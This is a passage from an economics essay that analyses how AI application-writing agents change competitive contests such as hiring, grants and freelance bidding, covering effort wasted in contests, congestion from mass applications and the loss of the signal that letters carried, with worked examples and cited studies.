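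Without luck, the contest is an *all-pay auction*, in which the highest effort always wins and nobody gets their effort back. Sorokin and Matros treat it as the limit of Tullock's model as r grows without bound. If Ana always made the same effort, Ben could beat her by doing slightly more, so both have to be unpredictable. If Ben is equally likely to spend any amount from 0 to 100, then spending 30 gives Ana a 30% chance of winning 100, so she breaks even on average. She also breaks even at any other amount in that range. In equilibrium, each spends 50 and gains nothing on average. In a particular contest, their combined spending can exceed the value of the prize, and *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* finds that this happens 50% of the time with two contestants and 44% with very many.

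Agents do not create a prisoner's dilemma in this contest. If only Ana has an agent that halves her costs, she can expect to keep 50, because matching the most effort Ben would find worthwhile costs her 50. Ben still expects to keep nothing. If he buys an agent too, each of them expects to lose the fee. So once Ana has an agent, Ben does better without one, however small the fee. A dilemma can arise only if luck matters enough to give the weaker contestant an expected gain that he could lose.

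Real contests do not match these predictions very closely. Dickson and colleagues discuss the "Tullock paradox", in which lobbyists spend far less than the favours they compete for are worth. In laboratory experiments, by contrast, people tend to spend too much. Dickson and colleagues explain that people value additional winnings less the more they have won, so they compete relatively hard for small prizes and less hard for large ones. Overconfidence is another possible explanation. Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, shows that contestants who overrate the effect of their own effort can together spend more than the prize is worth, and that greater overconfidence attracts more entrants. Applicants who believe everything a vendor promises about its agent might behave this way.

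A contest's structure also affects how much contestants spend. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) shows that when a contest consists of several battles, like a best-of-five series, the contestants' average total spending is always less than the value of the prize. The numbers in this section are therefore better for showing which changes help or hurt than for predicting how much anyone will spend.

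### Where the conclusion fails

**Unequal starting points.** Suppose that each unit of effort costs Ana 1 and Ben 2, perhaps because he is writing in his second language. Ana keeps 44.4 and Ben 11.1. If agents bring both to the same cost, each keeps 25. Ben gains 13.9, and would still be 8.9 better off after a fee of 5, while Ana loses 19.4. Only Ana is worse off, but their combined payoff still falls, because evenly matched contestants compete harder and they now spend 50 in total instead of 44.4. Cornes and Hartley show that in this model two contestants use up half of the prize if they are equal, and less if they are not.

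This only happens if the agents help Ben more than Ana. If they halve both costs, each unit of effort still costs him twice as much as it costs her, and the payoffs before the fee are still 44.4 and 11.1.

In all these examples, effort only helps contestants win the prize, but in some contests it also produces useful work. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (Thach, Chan and colleagues, 2026) studies online platforms where people compete to solve a client's problem. Losing entries can be useful too, since a client can combine several machine-learning programs into a better one. If agents double the contestants' efforts, the client gets twice as much useful work.

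That helps the client, but contestants can benefit as well if they own what they make. *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) models workers at the start of their careers who buy AI output and pass it off as their own. If the output has no value, as with a student's coursework, every worker loses in the equilibrium where the market can still tell which workers are able. If the output is valuable and AI is cheap, every worker gains.

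It also matters which kind of work AI makes easier. Qiu and colleagues separate creative work, which depends on a contestant's own expertise, from routine work, which does not. In their model, competition leads weaker contestants to do too much routine work, the kind that AI helps with most. They measured both kinds in nearly 1,500 scripts from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, and found that stronger contestants did more creative work but about the same amount of routine work. The competitions took place before ChatGPT came out, so the scripts are evidence of how contestants differed before they had strong AI, not of how it affected them.

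If agents made the job itself more valuable, both contestants could gain. But each of two equal contestants keeps only a quarter of any increase, so the job's value has to rise by more than 20 for them to gain after a fee of 5. An increase may not help them if it comes from their own efforts, a possibility Corchón allows for. If each unit of effort adds 0.25 to the prize, the effect is the same as if effort cost 0.25 less. The contestants make more effort, as they do whenever its cost falls, and each still keeps 25.

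**Better matching.** Ben may be competing for the job Ana wants only because he hasn't heard of another that would suit him just as well. If his agent finds one and nobody else applies for it, he and Ana can each get a job worth 100 with very little effort, and a fee of 5 hardly matters. This is the strongest case for agents that choose where to apply as well as write the application. It holds only if there are enough suitable jobs and the agents don't send everybody to the same ones.

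**Lasting differences between agents.** If effort with an agent always costs Ana half as much as it costs Ben, the advantages their agents give them never cancel out. After a fee of 5 each, Ana keeps 39.4 and Ben 6.1. She is better off than when neither had an agent, and he is much worse off. Vendors who sell a basic plan and a better one may create this difference, at least until Ben upgrades. After that, the two are equal again, but both have paid more for the better plan.

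### Who counts

So far "everyone" has meant the contestants, and the comparison has been with the same contest without agents. But that contest was already wasteful. Corchón notes that identical contestants would all gain if it were abolished. If Ana and Ben drew lots for the job, each would expect 50, so competing by hand leaves each of them 25 worse off, a loss five times the agent's fee. A much stronger contestant would prefer the contest to drawing lots if each unit of effort cost her less than about 41% of what it cost her rival. This threshold comes from Corchón's calculation for people who value the prize differently, which also works for differences in cost.

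The employer and the public have other interests. A hospital's patients care whether it hired the right nurses, not how much the nurses spent on their applications. If agents help the hospital choose better nurses, they may be worth having even if every applicant is worse off. If agents make it choose worse ones, the total harm is greater than the applicants' losses.

Vaccari treats fees as transfers from customers to sellers, so the costs to society are the effort, the computing and the development of the tools. If Ana and Ben each pay 5 for an agent that costs 1 to supply, they lose 10 between them, but the seller makes a profit of 8, so society loses only 2. In Cetemen and Ozdenoren's model too, the AI industry's profit is the difference between what society gains from AI and what the workers gain. They find that workers never gain unless society as a whole does.

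A lower price is better for customers, but it can increase waste. When AI was sold at cost, the strong applicant had to produce 200 units to prove her ability, which used up 80. Suppose that a single seller adds a markup of 0.5 per unit. Imitating her now costs the weak applicant 1 per unit instead of 0.5, so a letter of 100 units is enough. That letter costs the strong applicant 90, 10 more than before, but 50 of that is the seller's profit and only 40 goes on effort and computing. Vaccari proves more generally that if a monopolist's best offer lets employers tell the applicants apart, competition between sellers of the same technology would also do so, but the applicants would use up more resources in the process.

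## Congestion: more applications for the same number of jobs

If Ana uses the time her agent saves to send more applications, each one takes some of an employer's limited attention. *Congestion* occurs when a judge receives more submissions than she can examine, so each one gets less attention.

### Five readings each

Suppose 1,000 people are looking for work, there are 100 jobs, and each employer has time to read 50 applications. Together the employers can read 5,000 applications, or five per applicant. If everyone applies for five jobs, each employer receives about 50 applications and reads them all. If everyone gets an agent and applies for 50 jobs, each employer receives about 500 applications and reads one in ten. Each applicant still has five applications read on average, and there are still 100 jobs.

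The table shows how many of Ana's applications employers read, depending on what she and the other 999 do.

| | The others send 5 each | The others send 50 each |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana sends 5** | 5 | 0.5 |
| **Ana sends 50** | 49.6 | 5 |

These numbers come from sharing the 5,000 readings evenly over all the applications. If only Ana sends 50, there are 5,045 applications, each with a 99.1% chance of being read, so she can expect about 49.6 readings. (Counting employer by employer gives about 49.1, because her extra applications add to the pile only where she applies.) Sending 50 instead of five gets her about ten times as many readings, whatever the others do. If everyone else sends 50 and she sends five, probably none of hers will be read.

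Whether this is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how much time each application takes. Suppose writing one by hand takes an hour, and Ana stops at five because having another one read would be worth only about an hour of her time. With an agent, each application takes six minutes. Once the others send 50 each, another application has a one-in-ten chance of being read, so it is worth about six minutes to her and she stops at 50. She spends five hours on applications, the same as before she had an agent.

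Applicants in this example put all the time they save into more applications, but that would not always happen. If an application took one minute, everyone could apply for all 100 jobs in less than two hours and would still have five applications read. So congestion alone does not necessarily make applicants worse off.

It can do so by worsening the fit between people and jobs. Suppose that each applicant is well suited to five of the 100 jobs and, when writing by hand, applies only for those. Every application an employer reads then comes from a suitable person. When everyone sends 50, each employer still hears from about 50 suitable people, but also from about 450 unsuitable ones. If she reads 50 applications at random, about five will be from suitable people. Employers still read about five of Ana's applications, but on average only one in ten of those is for a job that suits her.

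An employer whose software could reliably pick out the 50 suitable people would lose nothing from the extra applications. She might even gain, since some applicants will suit jobs they would never have considered when applying by hand. But the software can only use what the applications reveal, and AI may change that too.

### Why applicants don't count the cost

When everyone sends 50 applications, one more from Ana gains her a tenth of a reading, and the other 999 applicants lose a tenth of a reading between them, too little for any of them to notice. Reading applications also takes the employer's time, which Ana doesn't pay for. At five minutes each, 50 applications take about four hours to read and 500 take nearly 42, so an employer who receives 500 must either spend a working week reading or leave most of them unread. If employers had time to spare, Ana's extra application wouldn't reduce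 the other applicants' readings, and it might help an employer find someone to hire.

The economist Alvin Roth lists congestion among the three failures a marketplace must manage (cited in Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026, *When Shippers Become Algorithms*). Part of his idea is that people need time to consider enough possible partners before the market closes. One of his examples is New York City's high schools, which made offers in rounds until 2003. Some pupils held several offers while others waited for them to decide, and the city sent about 30,000 pupils a year to schools they had not listed. A central algorithm that handled all the choices together cut that number to about 3,000. Pupils could list only five schools under the old system, so congestion can occur even where nobody applies very widely.

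Arnosti, Johari and Kanoria modelled this problem for labour markets and similar platforms in "Managing Congestion in Matching Markets" (2021). In their model, each application takes effort to send and each applicant takes effort to screen. Some of that effort is wasted because employers may never read an application, or may screen someone who has already taken another job. When employers are scarce, unread applications are the worse problem, and applicants face a tragedy of the commons. When employers are plentiful and applying takes little effort, most applicants find work, but employers spend so much effort screening unavailable people that some give up looking.

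Both sides can therefore lose, because applicants send letters that nobody reads and employers pursue candidates who have already taken other jobs. The employers' problem grows with the number of applications. If Ana is every employer's first choice and sends 50 applications instead of five, she can receive up to 50 offers instead of five. She can accept only one, so the other 49 employers would have to start again. There is little sign of this yet. According to Gem's *The 2026 recruiting benchmarks report is almost here*, which draws on 165 million applications, candidates accept 82% of offers, the highest rate since 2021.

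### Counting the applications

Most counts of applications come from firms that sell recruiting software. *For every 10 jobs, there are 2,539 applicants* (Royle, 2026) reports figures from Greenhouse, and Greenhouse's own *The Hire Standard* (2026) gives others for the United States. *The job application got faster. The job search got worse* (Walker, 2026) cites Ashby, and HR Dive (2026) summarises a report by Employ. *L'intelligenza artificiale cambia il lavoro, ma le carriere si fermano* (Grimaldi) gives the count of applicants from Workday's latest workforce report, published in October (Workday, 2026). *AI Is Reshaping Early Career Hiring Expectations, New ICIMS Data Reveals* (BioSpectrum Jobs) uses numbers from iCIMS. For British graduate schemes, the main source is a survey by the Institute of Student Employers, a membership body, which ISE (2026) summarises. *Graduates apply for school-leavers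 jobs as hiring dries up* (Brooks, 2026) adds the figure for 2023.

| Data from | Reported by | What is counted | Latest figure | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse | Royle | Applicants per job advertisement, mean | 254 | |
| Greenhouse, US | Greenhouse | Applications per hire | 199 (August 2026) | 249 (January 2026) |
| Ashby | Walker | Applications per hire | about 291 | about 100 (early 2021) |
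| Employ | HR Dive | Applications per job, mean | 258 (2025) | 207 (2024) |
| Workday | Grimaldi | Applicants per filled role, median | 69 | 58 (a year earlier) |
| iCIMS | BioSpectrum Jobs | Applicants per opening, mean | 31 (April 2026) | |
| ISE, UK | ISE, Brooks | Applications per graduate role, mean | 141 (2026) | 86 (2023) |

Greenhouse's figure per advertisement is more than three times Workday's, perhaps partly because Greenhouse's is a mean and Workday's is a median. For example, Greenhouse's 2,539 applicants for ten jobs could be 60 for each of nine jobs and 1,999 for the tenth, which would give a mean of 254 but a median of 60. Greenhouse's chief executive, Daniel Chait, told Royle that companies in the headlines get tens of thousands of applications for a role, while similar but less famous ones may get very few. The two figures could therefore describe much the same market.

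The vendors also have different customers. iCIMS's customers averaged about 34 applicants per job in 2025, but white-collar jobs attracted nearly twice as many, according to Recruiting Headlines' *Employers Prioritize ‘Efficiency’ in Hiring Plans*. Greenhouse's smallest customers receive 474 applications per hire and its largest 171. Counting per hire also gives higher figures than counting per opening, because some openings are never filled. At Greenhouse's American customers, one opening in three closes without a hire. If three jobs attract 100 applications each and one is never filled, there are 100 applications per opening but 150 per hire.

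Figures for applications per job can differ even within a single survey. The ISE survey covered 155 employers, more than 1.7 million applications and 31,577 hires and work placements, according to Times Higher Education's *Employers cut student work experience roles as demand rises*. That is about 54 applications for each person taken on, below the published averages of 141 per graduate role and 96 per apprenticeship. The averages may count every employer equally, so that a small scheme with a huge number of applicants raises them a lot, or some employers may not have answered every question.

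Data on applications per job seeker are scarcer. LinkedIn's chief executive, Dan Shapero, says that job seekers send 30% more applications than before the pandemic (Burleigh, 2026, *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*). Burleigh also cites the job platform Simplify, where the monthly average rose from 22 applications in 2024 to 45 in May 2025. A Greenhouse survey covered by Fortune (2025) found that nearly half of job seekers were sending more applications than the year before. The same Fortune article reports that applications through LinkedIn rose by more than 45% in a year. This is hard to reconcile with Shapero's 30% over a longer period, unless his figure is per person and many more people were applying.

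### How much of the rise is due to AI

The number of applications per job equals job seekers per job multiplied by applications per job seeker. AI agents mainly affect the second number. A weak labour market affects both, since more people compete for each job and those who expect rejection apply to more jobs.

The labour market has been weak. Burleigh reports that American job openings fell to 7.08 million in August 2026, a five-month low, and that monthly hiring was close to its lowest in ten years, excluding the pandemic. FE News' *Students urged to prepare for work from day one* (2026) reports that the job site Adzuna counted 8,383 graduate vacancies in Britain in July 2026, 45.6% fewer than a year earlier. Prospects, a British careers service, concludes that the economy has affected graduates' opportunities more than AI has, according to FE News' *Graduate Job Prospects Shaped more by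 the Economy and Public Sector Funding* (2026). That conclusion is about jobs lost to AI, not applications written with it, but Prospects' data support the view that more graduates are competing for work.

Gem finds that hiring is 30% below its 2021 level, which would raise applications per hire by 43% even if the number of applications had not changed. Recruiting teams are also 14% smaller, which by itself gives each recruiter 16% more applications to read. Gem reports that applications per recruiter rose by 93% overall, so the number of applications a company receives has probably risen by about two-thirds. That is still a large rise, but it is much smaller than the 412% increase per recruiter that Royle quotes from Greenhouse without a starting year.

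AI explains some of the evidence better than a shortage of jobs does. Applications for graduate jobs in Australia rose 23% in a year while employers' demand stayed stable, according to HireVue's *Global Early Careers Benchmark 2026*. In Workday's survey, 84% of job seekers had used AI in their search. *AI use in CVs and interviews challenges recruiters’ efforts to assess candidates* (2026) reports that the energy company EDF closed its British graduate scheme early after receiving 12,000 applications in three weeks, 10% more than the year before. EDF's head of early careers recruitment thinks AI probably contributed. The doubling at Simplify is also striking, but people who use a job-application platform are probably not typical, and a harder search would make them apply more even without AI.

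Other counts of applications stopped rising while AI kept spreading. iCIMS recorded 10% fewer applications in April 2026 than in March 2025, although openings rose 15%. Greenhouse's American customers received about as many applications in August as in January and made 27.7% more hires. In Britain, ISE's average was 141 applications per graduate vacancy in this year's survey, up from 140 a year earlier, so nearly all of the rise since 2023 came before that year. Over the same year, the share of employers who suspected or confirmed misconduct by applicants, mostly involving AI, rose from 85% to 92%.

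Vendors benefit when employers feel overwhelmed, which is a reason to doubt their most alarming numbers. Some vendors also publish falling numbers, which makes their data more believable. But none of them compares similar job seekers with and without agents in the same labour market, and without that comparison nobody can say what share of the rise is due to AI. AI very likely contributed, because it makes applying much easier and employers and applicants both report its use for this purpose, but the counts do not show that it caused the whole rise.

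### Costs, delay, fit and trust

Of every 1,000 applications that Greenhouse's American customers receive, 75 lead to a screening, 32 to a first interview and five to a hire. Ashby's data are closer to the example with five readings each. Job seekers are 50% less likely to get a first interview than five years ago, according to Recruiting Headlines' *About that Surge in Job Applications*. If that drop applies to each application, someone who now sends twice as many gets the same number of interviews as before.

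The burden on employers is less clear than the headlines imply, because the number of applications a recruiter can handle is not fixed. Recruiting Headlines' *The Hire Standard*, using Greenhouse data from more than 800 European organisations, reports that between 2022 and 2025 applications rose 385% and employers cut their recruiting teams by 57%, yet each recruiter made 113% more hires a month. Software probably did some of the extra work, and some applications probably got no attention.

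Congestion should also cause *delay*, but the evidence for this is mixed. Scott Dobroski of the job site Indeed told Walker that filling a role takes almost 25% longer than before the pandemic. But recent changes in hiring time do not follow the number of applications. Among Workday's customers, the median number of applicants rose 19% in a year, but filling a role still took about 60 days. Among Employ's customers, applications per job rose 24%, but the average time to fill a position fell from 67.7 days to 63.5. An employer that receives more applications need not take longer to hire if it ignores most of them.

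Employers disagree about *fit*. Shapero says they find it increasingly hard to tell who can do the job. But 94% of the employers in the ISE survey said they could "often or almost always" get the quality of graduates they needed, and Walker cites a Greenhouse survey in which about 49% of hiring managers said that using AI had improved the quality of candidates. These are opinions, and data on whether new hires stay and do well would be better evidence. Employ has tried to measure whether they stay. The share of new hires still in the job after three months fell from 93.9% in 2024 to 84.6% in 2025, which looks like worse matching. But its figure for first-year turnover also fell, from 23.7% to 12.1%. If 15.4% of new hires leave within three months, at least that many must leave within a year, so the two figures can't describe the same group and don't show whether matching got worse.

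*Trust* has probably fallen among both candidates and recruiters. Walker reports that in Greenhouse's surveys, 46% of candidates say they have less faith in hiring than before, and only 21% of recruiters are very confident that their systems do not reject qualified people. Of the job seekers in Greenhouse's 2025 survey who had lost trust, 42% blamed AI directly. Employers have also given candidates reason for distrust by advertising "ghost jobs", which they are not actively trying to fill. Greenhouse estimates that these make up between 18% and 22% of advertised jobs in a typical quarter. An agent can apply for them as easily as for real jobs, and each such application is wasted however well it suits the job.

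### Grants and conference papers

Research funding is closer to the example than hiring is, because a funder's budget limits the number of grants. The European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships attracted 10,360 applications in 2024 and 17,058 in 2025. There was money for roughly 1,650 fellowships each year, so the success rate fell from about one in six to about one in ten. AI may have contributed to the increase in applications by making proposals quicker to write, but cuts to American research funding in 2025 also gave scientists a reason to apply in Europe.

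The US National Institutes of Health gave more direct evidence in July 2025, when it announced that some researchers were submitting large numbers of applications, possibly written with AI, and that one had sent more than 40 in a single round. It limited each researcher to six a year, although it said that relatively few had been sending more than that. A few people with agents can therefore add many applications even when most applicants behave as before.

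A scientific conference can accept more papers when it receives more. NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences on machine learning, received 9,467 papers in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025. It accepted nearly three times as many in 2025, so its acceptance rate rose from about 20% to about 25%. But reviewers had to read more than twice as many papers, because a conference, unlike an employer, cannot leave nine in ten submissions unread. Much of the increase in submissions must come from the growth of the field, which was already rapid before chatbots could help write papers.

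### When agents crowd into the same place

The example spread applications evenly over the 100 jobs, but agents that choose where to apply might pick the same few. Ezaki and colleagues simulated this problem in freight. Every day for 30 days, 50 shippers, each controlled by a commercial language model, chose among 20 carriers. On the first day, up to 76% of the requests went to a single carrier. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all made the same carrier their most frequent first choice, and dividing the shippers among the three companies' models did not clearly reduce the crowding.

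The crowded carrier then raised its prices, and some shippers went elsewhere. Job markets lack such a quick correction, because an employer with 10,000 applicants does not usually cut the salary right away. Showing the agents how much capacity each carrier had left reduced concentration by a third and doubled the shippers' surplus (the value they got from the trades minus what they paid). A job site could show how many people have already applied. But an employer with few applicants may still reject all of them, whereas a carrier with spare capacity will take any load that fits.

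Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied a more abstract contest. Seven agents, built on small language models of 124 to 410 million parameters, repeatedly decided whether to try to use a shared resource that could serve between one and six of them at a time. Each agent saw how many had tried in recent rounds, and its model forecast how many would try next. If the resource could serve every agent that tried, those agents scored a point and the others lost one. If too many tried, the scores were reversed.

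Johnson compared five versions of the agents. The simplest ignored the past and tried to use the resource with a fixed probability. Others used identical or different models, adjusted their behaviour after wins and losses, or formed groups with similar agents. The simplest agents caused the fewest overloads when the resource could serve less than about half of the agents, but they lost this advantage above that point. When it could serve more than about 60%, the most sophisticated agents almost never overloaded it. Most versions ran 20 times for 500 rounds each, and the crossover also appeared with 11 and 15 agents.

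When there was room for only one agent, the most sophisticated population overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds. Yet the agents that followed their models' forecasts won 84.2% of the time. Johnson describes this as individual success amid collective failure, but a "win" includes holding back during an overload. At most one agent could get through in any round, and only in the 8.5% of rounds without an overload. These agents must therefore have won mostly by holding back, which would not get an applicant a job.

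The comparison with the simplest agents is also uneven. Johnson set their probability of trying equal to the resource's capacity divided by the number of agents, so they in effect knew how scarce it was. With seven agents and room for one, each tried one time in seven, and more than one would be expected to try in only about 26% of rounds. The other agents lacked that information, so their failures may be due as much to what they knew as to how intelligent they were.

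Hiring also differs because an employer with 500 applications still fills the job, perhaps with the wrong person, while Johnson's overloaded resource is useless to everyone who tries it. His agents have no abilities for a judge to compare, and they send no letters. Johnson reports that Mori and colleagues separately tested much larger commercial models in the same game and found that more capable models did worse. That answers the objection that the models were too small, but not the other objections. The crossover at 0.5 therefore doesn't show that better agents will make hiring worse when 1,000 applicants compete for 100 jobs, even though that ratio is 0.1.

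## Loss of information: when every application is well written

An employer with 500 applications can find the 50 suitable people only if the applications show who is suitable. Letters used to help, partly because a good one took some effort to write. Michael Spence's "Job Market Signaling" (1973) explains why the effort matters, using education as its main example. Even if a degree taught nothing useful, employers could learn from it, as long as people who would be worse at the job found it harder to get one. A signal must therefore be harder for weaker contestants to obtain, which economists call the *single-crossing condition*, and the difference must be large enough that they prefer to go without it.

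### What a good letter used to prove

Suppose now that Ana would do the job better than Ben, rather than equally well as before. She also finds it easier to write a carefully tailored letter, because she understands the advertisement at once and Ben has to look things up. The job is worth 100 to each of them, and avoiding the time and trouble of writing the letter is worth 30 to Ana and 60 to Ben. If only one of them sends a tailored letter, the employer hires that person. Otherwise the employer tosses a coin.

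Ana gains by writing if Ben doesn't, because she gets the job and keeps 70, compared with 50 from the coin toss. If Ana writes, Ben is better off not writing, because he would spend 60 on an even chance of winning 100. So only Ana writes, and the employer gets the better worker.

Now an agent will write the letter for either of them for 1. Both send one, the employer tosses a coin, and each ends up with 49 on average. Ana has lost 21 and Ben has gained 49, so together they are 28 better off, because nobody spends 30 on a letter any more. But the employer now hires Ben half the time. If Ana is worth 40 more to the employer than Ben, the employer loses 20 on average. Whether the three of them gain or lose overall depends on how much trouble the letters took and how much ability matters in the job. Either way Ben is better off, so lost information alone does not make every contestant worse off.

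The employer could respond by demanding a better letter, as in Vaccari's example. That fails if an agent makes writing one equally easy for Ana and Ben, since Ben would then meet any standard that Ana would. It also fails if letters cannot get much better, because there is little to add to a letter that already answers every point in a three-paragraph advertisement.

Letters can become less informative without becoming identical. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, model people who differ in their *natural action*, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and their *gaming ability*, which is how easily they can improve on that action for show. As the stakes rise, or the action becomes easier to manipulate, a judge learns more about people's gaming ability and less about their natural actions. An employer might still learn something from a letter, but perhaps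 only that the applicant has a good agent. Frankel and Kartik also show that letting more observers see an action can make it less informative for those who could already see it. If ten employers instead of one see an online profile, its owner has more reason to embellish it.

### Tailored proposals on Freelancer.com

On Freelancer.com, employers post small jobs and workers reply with a price, called a bid, and a short written proposal. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, which attracted 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. They compared the periods before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

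Galdin and Silbert measured how well workers tailored their proposals by having a language model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, score each proposal 0, 1 or 2 on nine questions. Five questions concern tailoring, such as whether the worker has clearly read the job description. The other four concern general quality, such as grammar and relevant experience. The tailoring questions count double, and a near-copy of another proposal by the same worker gets no credit for tailoring. They then rescale the total to run from 0 to 18. In a small check, the model's scores differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' scores differed from each other. The platform's records also show that before ChatGPT, workers took an average of about a minute and a half between opening an advertisement and applying.

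That is short, but it seems to have mattered. Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as cutting her bid by $26. The same worker scored higher when she spent longer on a proposal, and workers who had spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers rewarded tailoring, but Galdin and Silbert did not detect a reward for general quality. This fits Spence's theory, because a worker can reuse one polished text everywhere but has to read each advertisement to tailor a proposal to it.

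In April 2023 the platform introduced its own AI writing tool. Proposals written with it scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT, and workers who spent longer with the tool got lower scores. By 2024 a one-standard-deviation improvement in score was worth only about $15, and high scores no longer predicted five-star work. The time a worker spent still predicted it, but employers can't see that time.

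The scores also varied more, with a standard deviation of 4.6 instead of 3.0. Employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but they could no longer judge the worker well by that difference.

### Simulating a market without the signal

The data do not show directly whether employers began hiring less able people, because nobody observes ability. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the market as it was before ChatGPT. Each worker has an ability and a cost of doing the job, and chooses a bid and how much effort to put into the proposal. More able workers find that effort easier. Galdin and Silbert used the way bids and effort affected the chance of winning to infer which costs and abilities would make each worker's choices sensible. They then removed the proposals from the model, let the workers choose new bids, and calculated whom employers would hire.

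They estimate that employers would pay about $52 more for a worker whose ability is one standard deviation higher. But the information employers can see besides the proposal and bid, such as reputation and country, explains only about 3% of the differences in ability. Without proposals, employers therefore choose mostly on price. More able workers tend to have slightly higher costs, perhaps because they have better alternatives, so they are hired less often.

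In the simulation, employers hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. The changes are larger for some combinations of ability and cost:

| Change in the chance of getting hired | Cheapest fifth | Most expensive fifth |
|---|---|---|
| **Ablest fifth** | −14.9% | −24.1% |
| **Least able fifth** | +13.8% | +38.6% |

The least able and most expensive workers, whom a well-informed employer would least want, have the largest proportional gain in hiring. They still rarely get hired, because they started from a low rate.

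Average wages fall by 5% and the hiring rate by 1.5%. Workers' surplus, which is their pay minus the costs of applying and doing the work, falls by 4%. Employers' surplus rises by less than 1%, because employers save slightly more on wages than they lose by hiring worse workers. Total surplus falls by 1%. Ana and Ben together gained from cheap letters because a letter had cost Ana 30. These workers had little to save, because they had been spending a minute or two on each proposal.

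Two features of the simulation limit how far its results apply to other markets. It removes the signal completely, whereas tailoring was still worth $15 in the actual market. Bids on Freelancer.com also adjust with every job, but an employer who pays a fixed salary gets no discount for hiring the wrong person, so she might bear much more of the loss.

### The same platform after the tool arrived

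Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied Freelancer.com around the launch of the AI tool. They used 5.8 million bids for about 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing from January to September 2023. Their simpler measure of tailoring compares the words in the letter with those in the advertisement and gives more weight to words that are rare elsewhere.

Only workers on certain paid plans could use the tool, so Cui and colleagues could compare workers with and without access, before and after the launch. Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations, and workers who had tailored least before benefited most from access. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from the employer to the worker) weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared.

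The link with callbacks weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool, but also by 36% for letters written without it. Some of the letters in the second group may have been written with ChatGPT. Even so, a worker who still wrote her own letters probably benefited less from them because other people had stopped writing theirs, which is a negative externality of their decision.

Employers relied more on reputation instead. The link between a worker's reputation score and callbacks became 22% stronger. Yet the shares of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project stayed about the same. Bids and the prices of winning bids also stayed about the same.

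Most of this is consistent with the simulation, which predicts only a 1.5% fall in hiring even if proposals become useless. A smaller change would be hard to see in weekly data. The simulation's large effects are on which workers employers hire, which can change even if the number of hires doesn't, and Cui and colleagues do not estimate workers' ability. Their data also cover only the first five months after the launch, when workers still wrote many letters themselves.

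Wages are harder to reconcile, since a 5% fall should be easier to notice. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the average winning bid did fall by 4.6%, from $113 before ChatGPT to $108 after it. But that comparison covers three and a half years in which much else changed. The lowest bidder's share of awarded jobs also fell, from 24% to 16%, which would be unexpected if employers were relying more on price. However, with more than twice as many applications per job, the lowest bidder would probably win less often anyway. It seems more likely that the simulated fall in wages has not happened than that Cui and colleagues missed it.

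Cui and colleagues suggest that work histories partly replaced the lost information. But if Galdin and Silbert are right that visible characteristics explain only 3% of the differences in ability, relying more on those characteristics cannot replace much of it. Completion rates don't settle this, because an employer can accept mediocre work as complete. Ratings from later employers, who did not choose the worker based on the same letter, would be a better test.

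Capable newcomers lose because they have no reputation to show and their letters no longer set them apart, though how much they lose is harder to determine. Established workers gain because employers give reputation more weight. Weak writers can now pass as good ones, but access to the tool raised callbacks by only about 5%, and Cui and colleagues do not consider that result robust.

Tailoring was only one of many influences on callbacks, so the 52% figure does not mean that employers lost half of what they knew about applicants. Even before the tool, tailoring explained less than 0.03% of the variation in callbacks that other characteristics left unexplained, though figures like this are often tiny for events that are rare and hard to predict.

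The effort that workers put into editing may now be a signal. Workers submitted over 75% of the AI drafts within a minute. When a worker spent about three minutes longer than usual, her chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, which is a lot when the average is 0.44%. She may have edited more carefully when the job suited her. But Galdin and Silbert found that longer work with the tool went with lower scores, so editing may also make a letter more convincing in ways their score doesn't measure.

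### When AI makes judges more accurate

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) shows that AI help can either increase or reduce the information in an application. In its model, the quality of a pitch is the sum of the writer's effort, her expertise, the boost she gets from AI, and luck. Everyone has the same reason to make an effort, so the judge can allow for that. The effect of AI on information therefore depends on how the boost varies from person to person and whether it correlates with expertise.

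If e is expertise, g is the boost and s is the quality of the pitch, the judge's average squared error is

Var(e) · (1 − ρ²), where ρ² = (Var(e) + Cov(e, g))² / (Var(e) · Var(s))

Suppose that expertise and luck each have a variance of 1. When the boost varies, its variance is 0.25, and when it is correlated with expertise, the correlation is 0.5 or −0.5.

| Help from AI | Judge's average squared error |
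|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| The same for everyone | 0.50 |
| Varies, unrelated to expertise | 0.56 |
| Varies, helps experts less | 0.68 |
| Varies, helps experts more | 0.43 |

An equal boost does no harm, because the judge knows about it and raises her standards. A boost that varies at random acts like extra luck. Accuracy improves only if experts benefit more, and by enough to outweigh the extra randomness. With these numbers, that requires the correlation to be above about 0.22.

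Equal help destroyed the signal when Ana and Ben had agents, but it leaves the signal intact in Cowgill and colleagues' model, where AI adds to a skill instead of replacing it. Ana's agent wrote the whole letter, so her understanding of the job no longer mattered. In the model, an expert with AI still writes a better pitch than a non-expert with the same AI.

Cowgill and colleagues ran experiments in which job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with and without ChatGPT. Evaluators judged the writers' expertise, and the researchers compared these judgements with the writers' known backgrounds. Access to ChatGPT made the pitches better but more alike, and increased the evaluators' errors by 4–9%. Evaluators also wanted 6–9% more information from more expensive sources, such as background checks and market research.

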